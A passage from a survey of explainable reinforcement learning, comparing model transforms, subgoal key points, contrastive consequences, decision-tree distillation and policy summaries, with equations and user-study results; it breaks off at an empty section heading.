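*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines three roles. The *actor* is the learning agent. The *observer* expects the actor to behave in a certain way, and this expectation, called the *anticipated policy*, gives an action for only some states. The *explainer* has a possibly incomplete description of the environment and looks for the reason the actor's behaviour differs from the observer's expectation. One machine can be both actor and explainer.

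Their example is a taxi on a grid with one passenger. Each action costs a little, and dropping the passenger off at the right place earns a large reward. The observer expects the taxi to start by driving towards the passenger, but it drives somewhere else first. The explainer looks for the reason by changing the environment and retraining the taxi:

1. It lets the taxi drive through walls. The retrained taxi still doesn't head for the passenger, so overlooking the walls is not what misled the observer.
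2. It puts the walls back and lets the taxi drive without fuel. Now the retrained taxi heads straight for the passenger. The observer probably didn't know that the taxi needs fuel, and the real taxi was on its way to a fuel station.

Finkelstein and colleagues reverse model reconciliation by changing the robot's environment, rather than the person's model, until the robot does what the person expected. The changes show what the person may have got wrong. The advantage is that the explainer needs only some of the actions the person expects, not the person's model $M^R_h$.

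The disadvantage is that several wrong beliefs can lead to the same expectation. An observer who thinks the tank is full would also expect the taxi to go straight to the passenger, but would learn nothing from hearing that taxis need fuel. The method also does not guarantee a complete explanation. If the observer knows about neither the fuel constraint nor the walls, the search stops once it has found the fuel constraint, and the observer may then wonder why the taxi takes such a roundabout route to the fuel station.

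To state the problem exactly, let $\mathbb{A}(M)$ be the policy that the actor learns in environment $M$, and let $\tilde{\pi}$ be the anticipated policy. The explainer looks for a sequence of changes, called transforms, that turns $M$ into an environment $M'$ in which the actor's policy $\pi' = \mathbb{A}(M')$ satisfies

$$\pi'(\phi(s)) = \psi(\tilde{\pi}(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ that } \tilde{\pi} \text{ covers}.$$

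Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ translate the states and actions of $M$ into those of $M'$. They are needed because a transform can merge states. For example, if it ignores the fuel level, "at the corner with a full tank" and "at the corner with an empty tank" become the same state. The goal is to find the sequence that works and changes the environment least, which Finkelstein and colleagues measure by counting single changes.

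They also point out that for any two policies, some transform makes them match. A transform therefore explains something only if it makes sense to the observer, and somebody has to choose the list of transforms with that in mind.

The experiments used five kinds of transform, which researchers originally developed to speed up planning. One ignores part of the state, another drops a precondition, and a third ignores facts that an action makes false. The other two deal with uncertainty, either by replacing an action's possible outcomes with the most likely one or by letting the actor pick the outcome it prefers. Suppose a robot crossing a frozen lake keeps well away from the holes, but someone expected it to take the shortest route. If the robot takes that route after being retrained in a version of the task where its steps always go as intended, the person probably overlooked the chance of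 slipping.

Like the search for Fetch, this one tries the smallest changes first, but each test requires training a policy instead of running a planner. In the experiments, training took between 600,000 and 1,000,000 episodes, or attempts at the task, of up to 60 steps each. At one step per second, a million full-length episodes would take a physical robot nearly two years, so the method needs a simulator. The number of tests also grows quickly. Finkelstein and colleagues allowed at most three changes at a time, but 20 possible changes still give 1,350 combinations.

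They tried two ways to reduce the computation. One is to start from the policy the actor has already learned and first update the states the change affects directly, such as those next to a removed wall. The other is to test changes in groups. If removing all the walls at once makes no difference, the search skips removing them one by one. This can miss an explanation, because removing a single wall might produce the expected route when removing all of them produces a different one.

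Finkelstein and colleagues tested three versions of the search in twelve simulated environments, two of them with several agents. Each version's score was the share of states covered by the anticipated policy where the retrained actor did what the observer expected. The basic search scored highest but was slow, taking more than seven times as long in one environment as the version with both shortcuts. That version scored 84% in its worst single-agent environment and lost up to 10% in the multi-agent ones.

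The observers in these tests were programs, not people, and they planned with part of the environment missing, such as the walls or the fuel constraint. Many of the transforms also remove parts of the environment, so the observers' mistakes were of a kind the search could easily represent. Real people may have wrong beliefs that don't match any of the listed transforms.

The explainer also needs to know the environment's facts and preconditions, even if the actor doesn't. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a method that learns only the one statement an explanation needs. The method starts from the person's alternative plan, a simulator, and a list of concepts the person uses, each with a classifier that recognises it in a state.

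One of their tests uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent jumps over a skull to get to a key. A person asks why it doesn't just walk left. Walking left fails in the simulator, so the method lists every concept absent at that moment as a possible missing precondition, then samples similar states. If walking left works in a state where one of these concepts is absent, the method removes that concept from the list. In this example, "no skull on the left" remains on the list. If no concept remains, the explanation needs one that the person's vocabulary lacks. When the alternative works but its cost is too high, a similar search finds the concept that raises the cost.

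Sreedharan and colleagues had 48 graduate students play a box-pushing puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. After a mistake, some saw the missing precondition, and the others saw an image that highlighted the important parts of the screen. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. The difference is fairly good evidence that the precondition explanations were useful, because it measures what people could do afterwards, not just what they thought of the explanations. But the method as published covers only actions with predictable outcomes. It also treats the person's model as empty, so the robot may tell them something they already know.

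### Finding the step that the person missed

Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, use the person's expectation to choose which of the robot's steps to mention. They imagine a user who puts a dirty shirt in the washing machine and asks the robot to wash it. The robot takes the shirt out. The explanation "Because the shirt was in the washing machine" describes what triggered the action, but the user needs to hear about a later step, soaking the shirt in warm water before washing it.

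To find such steps, the robot learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then calculates how important each state on its best route is:

1. Start from the state $s$ and simulate a few random actions.
2. Let the robot's policy take over until it reaches the goal or comes back to $s$.
3. Repeat this many times. The importance of $s$ is the share of runs that came back.

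An open room has many routes to the goal, so the robot rarely returns to the same spot. But if it has to pick up a key, it returns to the key nearly every time.

This number also has a causal interpretation. Imagine an intervention that either allows the robot to take its best action in $s$ (*allow* = 1) or forbids it (*allow* = 0). The average causal effect of allowing the action is

$$P(\text{goal} \mid do(\textit{allow}=1)) - P(\text{goal} \mid do(\textit{allow}=0)) = 1 - P(\text{goal} \mid do(\textit{allow}=0)).$$

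The notation $do(\cdot)$ means that someone sets the variable from outside instead of observing it. The first term is 1 because the trained robot reaches the goal if nothing interferes. The importance of a state therefore approximates how often the robot would fail if it couldn't take its best action there.

Sakai and colleagues then pick out subgoals, the points on the route where importance drops from above average to below average. This gives one subgoal for each bottleneck instead of several neighbouring states.

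In the last step, the person gives the sequence of actions they expected to work, and the robot runs it through the world model. The subgoals that this sequence never reaches are the key points, and the robot mentions the earliest one.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to pick up a key, go through a door and reach a green square. Importance was high when the agent took the key (step 7), passed through the door (steps 14 to 16) and reached the goal (step 20). The questioner was wrong about where the door was, so in their sequence of actions the agent picked up the key but never got through the door. That sequence missed two important points, the door and the goal, and the explanation was the agent passing through the door.

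Sakai and colleagues also used untrained agents as stand-ins for listeners, giving them small extra rewards for reaching certain states. An agent rewarded for reaching the key and the door learned the best route in fewer attempts than agents rewarded for reaching two random states, unless the random pair included one of those subgoals. Adding a first and then a second subgoal made learning faster, but adding more made no significant difference. So two hints seem to be enough for this puzzle, at least for a learning program.

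Sixty people aged 16 to 54 then rated explanations. They could see only the nine squares in front of the agent, so they didn't know where the key and the door were. In one part of the study, the explanations showed the whole route, the subgoals or random steps from the route. Participants rated subgoals above random steps in every respect, and found subgoals more succinct than the whole route.

The overall rating correlated strongly with whether participants felt able to predict the route ($r = 0.74$) and hardly at all with whether they found the explanation succinct ($r = 0.08$). But among explanations that scored 4 or 5 for predictability, the succinct ones averaged 4.07 overall and the others 3.23. Among those that scored lower, the succinct ones did no better (1.98 against 2.17). This suggests that a minimal explanation is better than a longer one only if it still gives the person what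 they need.

In another part of the study, participants received either all the key points or only the first as the reason for the agent's next action. Both versions scored above 4 out of 5 for making the reason clear. The only significant difference was that participants found the single key point more succinct, but their overall ratings of it varied more. Sakai and colleagues think some people were content to know that the agent needed the key, while others wanted to know what came next.

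These are all ratings, and nobody tested whether participants could predict the route. In the procedure Sakai and colleagues describe, participants also never say what they expected the agent to do, so the study doesn't show whether the method can find a real person's mistake.

The method also assumes that robot and person describe the world using the same states and disagree only about the effects of actions. It needs an accurate world model, and the calculation becomes very slow when there are many states. It fails on roads where it is hard to turn back. A driver who leaves the motorway at the wrong junction won't pass that junction again, so the method gives it low importance even though the choice matters a great deal. For such cases, Sakai and colleagues suggest measuring how much expected reward the robot loses if it can't take its best action.

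### Comparing what would happen

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, answer "why this and not that?" by simulating both and reporting the difference. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. Someone asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

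The question describes only part of a policy, so the method first has to complete it. The agent already has values $Q_t(s,a)$ for its own policy. The method adds a bonus $Q_I$ for the actions that the person mentioned,

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a),$$

and the foil policy takes whichever action now has the highest value. The agent learns the bonus in simulation, from an extra reward for each action $a_f$ that the person suggested in place of the agent's own choice $a_t$:

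$$R_I(s,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\, e^{-\left(d(s,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2} \left[R(s,a_t) - R(s,a_f)\right](1+\epsilon).$$

The bracket is what the suggested action loses compared with the agent's choice, and $\epsilon$ adds a little more so that the suggestion wins. The exponential makes the bonus fade with the distance $d$ from the current state $s_t$, so the foil policy gradually turns back into the agent's own. The discount factor $\gamma_f$ controls how literally the agent takes the suggestion. At 0 it always does what the person said, and near 1 it can make a detour if that lets it follow the suggestion more often later. (The paper prints the two rewards in the bracket the other way round. That would discourage the suggested action whenever it earns less, so it is presumably a slip.)

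The method then simulates both policies for a number of steps and translates the results into terms a person understands, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". Someone has to choose these terms in advance and train a classifier for each, and they can also mark outcomes as good or bad. The explanation lists what happens only under the agent's policy, and a longer version adds what happens only under the foil.

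When outcomes are uncertain, the explanation depends on which simulation the robot reports. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest taking the most probable next state at every step, but this can hide the risk that the agent is avoiding. Suppose the foil route passes ten traps, with a 5% chance of slipping into each. The most probable run avoids them all, but the chance of falling into at least one is about 40%. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the robot could instead use the full range of possible runs, which would solve this problem but give the person more to take in.

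In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and picked the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and ones with plenty of information to short ones. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The explanations also contrasted the agent's choice with its second-best option rather than with anything the participants had asked about.

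*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gives more encouraging results for short contrasts, though for agents with explicit beliefs and goals rather than learned policies. Contrastive explanations stayed about the same length even when full explanations got longer, and people who received them reported more trust and better understanding. According to the paper, the foil (the alternative used in the contrast) has to match what the user actually expected.

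### How the three methods would explain the taxi

The differences between the three methods are easiest to see when they all explain the same surprise. In the table, the taxi drives to the fuel station, but the observer expected it to fetch the passenger first.

| | Model transforms | Key points | Expected consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Finkelstein and colleagues | Sakai and colleagues | van der Waa and colleagues |
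| Needed from the person | Expected actions in some states | A full sequence of actions | An alternative way of acting |
| Also needed | Transforms the person understands, and a lot of retraining | An accurate world model, and states that both share | An accurate world model, and a list of outcomes |
| Explanation | The taxi can't drive without fuel | The taxi refuels at this station | If it went to the passenger first, it would run out of fuel |
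| Left unexplained | Whether the person had this wrong belief or another one | Why the step is necessary | Which of the person's beliefs was wrong |

For this taxi, the consequence is probably the most informative answer. The observer learns that the taxi needs fuel and that it doesn't have enough, which corrects either mistake they might have made. Listing consequences works less well when the person cannot see what causes them. For example, someone who hears that the other route ends in a crash may still wonder why.

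All three methods look for disagreements about how the world works, and are much worse at finding disagreements about goals. None of the five kinds of transform gives the taxi a different goal, and the key-point method assumes that the robot and the person want to reach the same state. If a robot leaves a cold can in the refrigerator because the person will want it later, only a comparison of consequences could show that reason, and only if the designer had listed "a cold can is left for later" as an outcome.

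The methods also assume the person has said what they expected, but many people just ask "why?". *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) notes that earlier work on language models had not tested whether the models infer this unstated expectation, or foil, as people do.

### Newer methods

Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2022; journal version 2025) found a way to explain risks that a single simulated run would miss. While the agent learns its policy, a separate network for each source of reward learns from the same experience. For example, one network gets only the penalties for stairs, with the minus sign removed, so it learns how strongly the stairs affect each state. When a person asks why the robot didn't take another route, the system simulates both routes and compares these influences. A route past the stairs shows a strong influence from them even if the robot doesn't fall down them in the simulation.

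They tested this with 81 people, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down around some obstacles, one colour of which was dangerous. The researchers decided which colour was dangerous only after each participant's first prediction, so that everyone began with a wrong guess. Participants then saw one of several kinds of explanation and made two more predictions:

| Explanation | Both predictions right |
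|---|---|
| Influence of each reward source | 86% |
| Average $Q$ value of each route | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Each group had only about 20 people, and only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. The study is still one of the more convincing ones here because it begins with a real surprise and tests predictions. But the influences are only an approximate account of the policy. In 72% of cases, their sum pointed to the action the agent took, rising to 83% in cases where at least one influence was strong.

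Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) show the person a state of the world that would have led to the action they expected. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, they train a world model in reverse, so that it predicts the previous state from an action and its result. Given the action the person expected, the model generates a picture of the world as it would have been before that action. In one of their examples, a robot acts differently depending on the colour of a pallet. A person who learns this can change the pallet, even if they can't retrain the robot. Marfil and colleagues stress that counterfactuals in robotics need to be feasible, but this method doesn't guarantee that the picture will show a change someone can make.

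Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen where the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify the problem by choosing an object and a description of what had happened to it. They were right 65% of the time with the generated pictures and 27% without them, compared with 6% for guessing. They took about the same time either way. However, the agents had only seen the kitchen in its original state, so the pictures probably showed it much as it was before the change. The task may have been close to spotting the difference between two images, which is easier than understanding a policy.

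Testing a change to the state of the world takes much less computation than testing a change to its rules, because the robot can run its existing policy in the new situation. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) do this for self-driving cars in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. A language model queries a driving simulator about what would happen if a certain vehicle were absent, or if a car turned at a certain moment. If a car brakes only when another vehicle is present, that vehicle is the likely reason. This wouldn't work for the taxi's fuel constraint, because a taxi that has learned to refuel will keep doing so after the constraint is removed, until it is retrained.

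The queries raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% across ten driving scenarios and five language models. For four of the models, they also made it 23% easier to predict a car's goal from the explanation. Another language model judged the explanations and predicted the goals, so it is unclear how much the explanations would help people.

Other work has made it easier for people to say what they had in mind. Many earlier methods only compare single actions from a fixed list, which doesn't suit a motor that can run at any speed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends them to continuous actions and looks for alternatives that stay as close as possible to what the agent did. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn an ordinary question into one of three kinds of foil:

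- a particular action, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts for a while;
- a style of behaviour, such as "more conservative";
- a completely different policy, such as switching the pump on and off, for which a language model writes the code.

For styles, the system changes how quickly the agent's actions vary. If $a_t$ is the agent's action at time $t$, the new action is

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}).$$

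A value of $\alpha$ below 1 smooths the actions out, and a value above 1 exaggerates the changes.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a controller that keeps the water in two connected tanks at set levels. After a change of target, the level in one tank first moves the wrong way, which would puzzle someone watching. The explanation system simulated the opposite behaviour, which fixed the first tank but made the same problem worse in the other, so control was worse overall. With GPT-4.1, the system recognised the type of question in 97.5% of attempts on 90 questions the researchers had prepared. They didn't test it with users.

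*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as confined to simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari games. The tanks and the driving scenarios are somewhat more complex, but they are also simulations.

Researchers also compare learned policies with each other, but a difference in behaviour may reveal little about its cause. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates each agent's policy with logical rules and measures how far apart the rules are. In one environment, two agents trained for the same task ended up almost as different from each other as from their adversary, probably because they had divided the work, for example by covering different landmarks. A person who understood the agents' goal but expected them to behave alike would be surprised.

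Explanations of learned policies can also go out of date quickly, because many of these policies choose each action afresh and don't commit to a plan. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an agent that announced its intentions aloud. When the policy dropped an intention partway through, the agent's next action visibly contradicted what it had just said. The paper attributes a weaker bond between the participants and the agent to these contradictions. The explanations of van der Waa and colleagues carry the same risk when they describe what the agent will mostly do over the next several steps.

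## How can a policy be made readable to a person?

The methods for learned policies in the previous section start from something the person expected. Other methods start from the policy itself and put it in a form that a person can follow, ideally before anything surprises them. There are three main ways to do this. A learning algorithm can copy the policy into a decision tree or a short program, the robot can answer questions about its policy in words, or the robot can show a few examples of its behaviour so that the person can work out the rest.

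### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and each branch ends in an action. For the taxi that has to refuel, the first question might be whether the tank is nearly empty. If it is, the taxi drives to the fuel station. If not, the next question is whether the passenger is on board. If so, the taxi drives to the destination, and otherwise it drives to the passenger. A program with the same rules would be a few lines long. A neural network may produce the same actions, but it computes them from a large set of numbers that a person can't interpret.

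Good trees are hard to learn by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and then train a tree to imitate it. Their algorithm, VIPER, works roughly like this:

1. Let the network control the robot, and record each state and the action the network chose.
2. Train a tree to predict these actions.
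3. Let the tree control the robot, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 is there because a tree that makes one small mistake can end up in a state the network never visits, where it has no example to copy. This loop comes from an older algorithm called DAgger. VIPER adds a weight for each state,

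$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the network can expect from $s$. The weight is the most that a single wrong action could cost. VIPER resamples the data so that states with a high weight appear more often, and the tree spends its questions on them. The resulting trees were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's. One with fewer than 1,000 nodes played the video game Pong perfectly, although it worked from the positions of the ball and paddle and not from the picture on the screen.

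The usual measure of fit is fidelity, the share of test states in which the tree $\hat{\pi}$ and the network $\pi$ choose the same action:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\right].$$

Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking policies by how often they agree with the network can put a worse policy above a better one. In the task they construct, one policy agrees with the network in nearly every state it visits but earns nothing, while another disagrees in a large share of states but earns almost the maximum. The same could happen with the taxi. Suppose one tree matches the network in 99 of 100 states but drives past the fuel station with an empty tank in the remaining one. A tree that matches in only 70, because it often takes a different route of the same length, drives the taxi better.

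The second tree isn't clearly the better explanation, though, because someone who reads it will expect the wrong turn in 30 states out of 100. Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy whose safety they could prove, and they could run the tree in place of the network, so they needed it to perform well. A person who wants to predict the network needs a tree that agrees with it. A copied policy's high rewards are therefore weak evidence that it explains the original well.

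The other difficulty is size. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees limited to 15 questions per decision contain about 1,800 questions in total, and trees limited to 20 contain about 4,200. A person could follow a single decision through such a tree but could not read all of it. The paper also reports which features the questions use most often, which gives a rough idea of what the policy responds to. The most common is the distance to the nearest target, at 18%.

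Trees smaller than VIPER's may be possible, since according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches off a copied tree and uses the number of leaves (end points) as a stand-in for how readable it is. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) instead translates all the policies into a common language and uses the time and memory each needs to run for this. These measures take much less work than user studies, but a tree with ten leaves is still unreadable if its branches test the raw voltage of a sensor. Some policies also can't be copied accurately by a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the original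 policy poorly also performs poorly.

### Answering questions in words

A person rarely needs the whole tree. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, have the robot describe only the part of its policy that someone asks about. The robot needs a list of facts that people have words for, and a test for each one that shows whether it holds in a given state. When someone asks "When do you do that?", the robot

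1. collects all the states in which it takes the action;
2. finds the shortest combination of facts that covers those states and no others;
3. puts the phrases for those facts into a ready-made sentence.

Suppose three such facts describe the kitchen robot's state: whether there is a cold can in the refrigerator, whether the person is going out later, and whether the robot's battery is full. Each is either true or false, so there are eight possible states.

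| | Battery full | Battery not full |
|---|---|---|
| No cold can, not going out | Pantry | Pantry |
| No cold can, going out | Pantry | Pantry |
| Cold can, going out | Pantry | Pantry |
| Cold can, not going out | Refrigerator | Refrigerator |

The robot goes to the pantry in six of the states. If two of these six states differ in only one fact, that fact doesn't change what the robot does there, so the robot can merge the two states and drop the fact. This removes the battery from every row. The first two rows then merge into "no cold can", and the second and third into "going out". The answer is "I go to the pantry when there is no cold can in the refrigerator or when you are going out later."

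This sentence covers both reasons Sakai and Nagai's robot might have had, but it doesn't show which one applies today. A person can find out by asking a more specific question, such as "Why didn't you go to the refrigerator?" The robot then compares the present state with the states in which it would have gone there, and answers with the fact that differs, "Because you are going out later." The robot compares two sets of states, not its model with the person's, so it may name a fact that the person already knows. It also still hasn't mentioned that it is saving the can.

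Hayes and Shah applied their approach to hand-written rules, policies stored as tables and neural networks. The number of possible states doubles with each new fact, so 20 facts give more than a million, and a robot will have visited only some of them. The shortest description can then be based on the wrong fact. If the person has so far gone out every Friday and on no other day, "on Fridays" covers the same recorded states as "when you are going out later" and is shorter.

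Language models can describe a whole policy without a fixed list of facts. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a program to turn everything an agent observes and does over 50 attempts into text, which GPT-4 Turbo then summarises. It generates ten summaries and keeps one of middling typicality, because the most typical ones tend to be too general and the least typical too specific. One agent had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only a few squares around itself. The summary described the agent as following the wall on its right, a pattern that is hard to see in a list of states and actions.

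Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each of several agents and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the language model covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the language model's points. They all rejected its claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". The method does not tie a summary to the conditions the policy uses. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by first copying the policy into a decision tree, which the language model then explains, though any mistakes in the tree carry over into the explanation.

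### Showing the states that matter

A robot can also just show what it does. It can't show every state, so it needs a way to choose. One common choice is the states in which the robot's decision makes the most difference. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the measure of importance as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the values of the best and the worst action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the definition varies between environments, because the possible actions do. One alternative would be the gap between the best action and the second best. With made-up values for the taxi, the two measures disagree:

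| State | Best | Second best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, full tank | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Road beside a river | 8.0 | 7.9 | −10.0 | 18.0 | 0.1 |
| Last turning before the fuel station, tank nearly empty | 7.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 |

The first measure ranks the river highest, although nobody needs to see that a taxi stays out of a river. The second ranks the turning highest, which does show something about the taxi. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* found a real case of obvious decisions ranking highest. In a version of Pac-Man, the states with the highest importance had Pac-Man right next to the food. Whether he eats it or moves away makes a large difference to the score, but a viewer hardly needs help understanding that decision.

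Even so, showing important states seems to work better than showing an arbitrary selection. HIGHLIGHTS, the best-known method of this kind, makes a video of short clips around important states. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original HIGHLIGHTS study, in which people judged the relative skill of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training more accurately from these clips than from other kinds of summary. The paper argues that importance alone mostly shows an agent at its best, so it adds clips meant to show the agent's limitations. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), people who saw how a robot acted in critical states developed more appropriate trust in it than people who watched it over time. The study measured this partly by whether participants took control in situations the robot probably couldn't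 handle.

Admoni and colleagues compared their written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study with 192 people, and 75.5% preferred the text. Each participant was then given one kind of summary and had to choose which of three short videos showed the matching agent. Both groups did better than guessing, with no significant difference between them on any of the three questions. The study therefore did not show that the text taught people more about the agents, although most of them preferred it.

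### Modelling how the viewer learns

Choosing examples by importance doesn't take into account what the viewer will conclude from them. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) models the viewer as someone who infers the robot's reward function from the examples. This reverses the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

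Their robot is a simulated self-driving car. Its reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and the amount of turning. The viewer knows the features but not the weights $\theta$. If $\xi_i$ is the route the car takes in the $i$-th example, the viewer's belief after $n$ examples is

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta).$$

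The car looks for the traffic situations that move this belief furthest towards the car's true weights. A tight merge is informative because aggressive and defensive cars drive differently there, whereas they drive the same way on an empty road.

The result depends on $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$, which describes how the viewer reasons. An exact viewer rules out every $\theta$ for which the car's route is even slightly worse than the best one. For such a viewer, one example was enough to rule out every $\theta$ except the true one. An approximate viewer can't see such small differences and rules out $\theta$ only when its best route looks clearly different from the one the car took. Huang and colleagues tried five approximate viewers, which needed more examples.

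They tested the sequences on 161 people, after excluding 30 who failed an attention check. For each of six new situations, participants picked the car's route from four options and stated their confidence. The single example chosen for an exact viewer did poorly. The best of the five approximate versions did significantly better ($p = 0.025$), but it was picked after the results were in, and most of the others did little better than the exact version. Even the best version did not significantly outperform eight situations chosen at random ($p = 0.23$).

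People who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. In the situations where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The examples had been chosen for someone who weighs up rewards, so they misled people who were looking for a habit. Huang and colleagues then required the examples to include every type of manoeuvre, and the best approximate version narrowly beat the random examples ($p = 0.049$, uncorrected for multiple tests). The number of examples made no difference by itself ($r = 0.03$).

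*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the assumption about the viewer is wrong. It compared two kinds of viewer. One infers the agent's goal from the examples and then works out how to reach it. The other has no notion of a goal and expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. In the terms used here, the first viewer reconstructs part of $M^R$, while the second reconstructs only $\pi^R$.

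Simulated viewers predicted actions much less accurately when they got the wrong kind of summary. In a gridworld with coloured squares, viewers predicted 78% or 100% of the test actions, depending on their type, when they got the kind of summary meant for them, and 11% or 22% when they didn't. In a simulation of HIV treatment, where the agent chooses drugs according to blood values, the wrong kind of summary reduced accuracy from 67% or 78% to 33%.

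The researchers then had 147 people study one of these summaries and predict nine actions.

| | Summary for a viewer who compares | Summary for a viewer who infers goals | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Gridworld | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, the summary made for comparison worked significantly better. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% of participants described comparing the new patient with the examples, and only one participant described anything like inferring a goal. In the gridworld, the type of summary made no difference on average. Some people inferred goals, others made comparisons, and many answers were too vague to classify.

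How people reasoned made a much bigger difference there. Participants who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and those who described comparing squares got 27%. The groups were small (20 and 11 people), and people who could state the agent's goal may simply have paid more attention. But the result fits the idea that a viewer who knows the agent's goal can handle states that look unlike any of the examples.

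People also used features that neither model included. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it used only colour. This may be one reason they did so much worse than the simulated viewers with matching summaries.

### Choosing examples that correct a belief

The methods above give the same examples to everyone. If the robot has an estimate of what this viewer believes, it can choose the examples that would change that belief, and the summary becomes an explanation of a difference. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025) do this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*. They assume that the viewer knows the states, the actions and what the actions do, but not the robot's reward function $R^*$. The viewer's belief takes the form of a set $\mathcal{R}$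 of reward functions that they consider plausible. The value of showing action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} P(a \mid s, R_i)},$$

where $P(a \mid s, R)$ is the probability that a robot with reward $R$ would choose $a$. Better actions are more probable, but no action is impossible.

Suppose a robot goes around a rug because it has learned not to dirty it, and the viewer doesn't know this. At the edge of the rug, the probability of turning is 0.9 under the true reward but averages only 0.3 over the rewards the viewer considers plausible, so showing the turn is worth $0.9/0.3 = 3$. In an empty corridor, the probability of going straight is 0.9 in both cases, so showing it is worth only 1. Once the viewer knows about the rug, the value of showing another turn there falls towards 1, and the robot gains more by showing something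 else. Importance doesn't adjust in this way, because it depends on the gap between action values, which stays the same however much the viewer knows.

This is close to model reconciliation, except that the viewer has to infer the correction from evidence and can be wrong only about the reward. Choudhury and colleagues report that their examples helped simulated viewers estimate the reward better than ordinary demonstrations did. They have not yet tested the method with people, whose starting beliefs are much harder to obtain than a simulated viewer's.

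Other summaries depend on the viewer's task. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider a person who can temporarily take over from a self-driving car but incurs a penalty for doing so. The person needs to know where the car drives badly enough to justify taking over. Needless lane changes on an empty road don't matter much, even if they are frequent.

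To choose a summary, Menkes and colleagues score each candidate set of clips by training a simple classifier on it and checking how well the classifier predicts the car's actions outside those clips. They tested this with 160 people and a simulated car that drove well in three lanes but in the leftmost lane did nothing except speed up or slow down. Participants watched five clips and then chose which of two situations they would take over in. Those who saw a high-scoring summary chose better than those who saw a low-scoring one ($p = 0.02$). Every group saw a summary, so some of this difference may come from poor summaries being misleading. In an earlier pilot study, participants asked to recognise an agent from its summary concentrated on collisions and paid little attention to speed or lane changes. The classifier doesn't have this bias, so it is an imperfect model of the viewer.

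### A study with a physical robot

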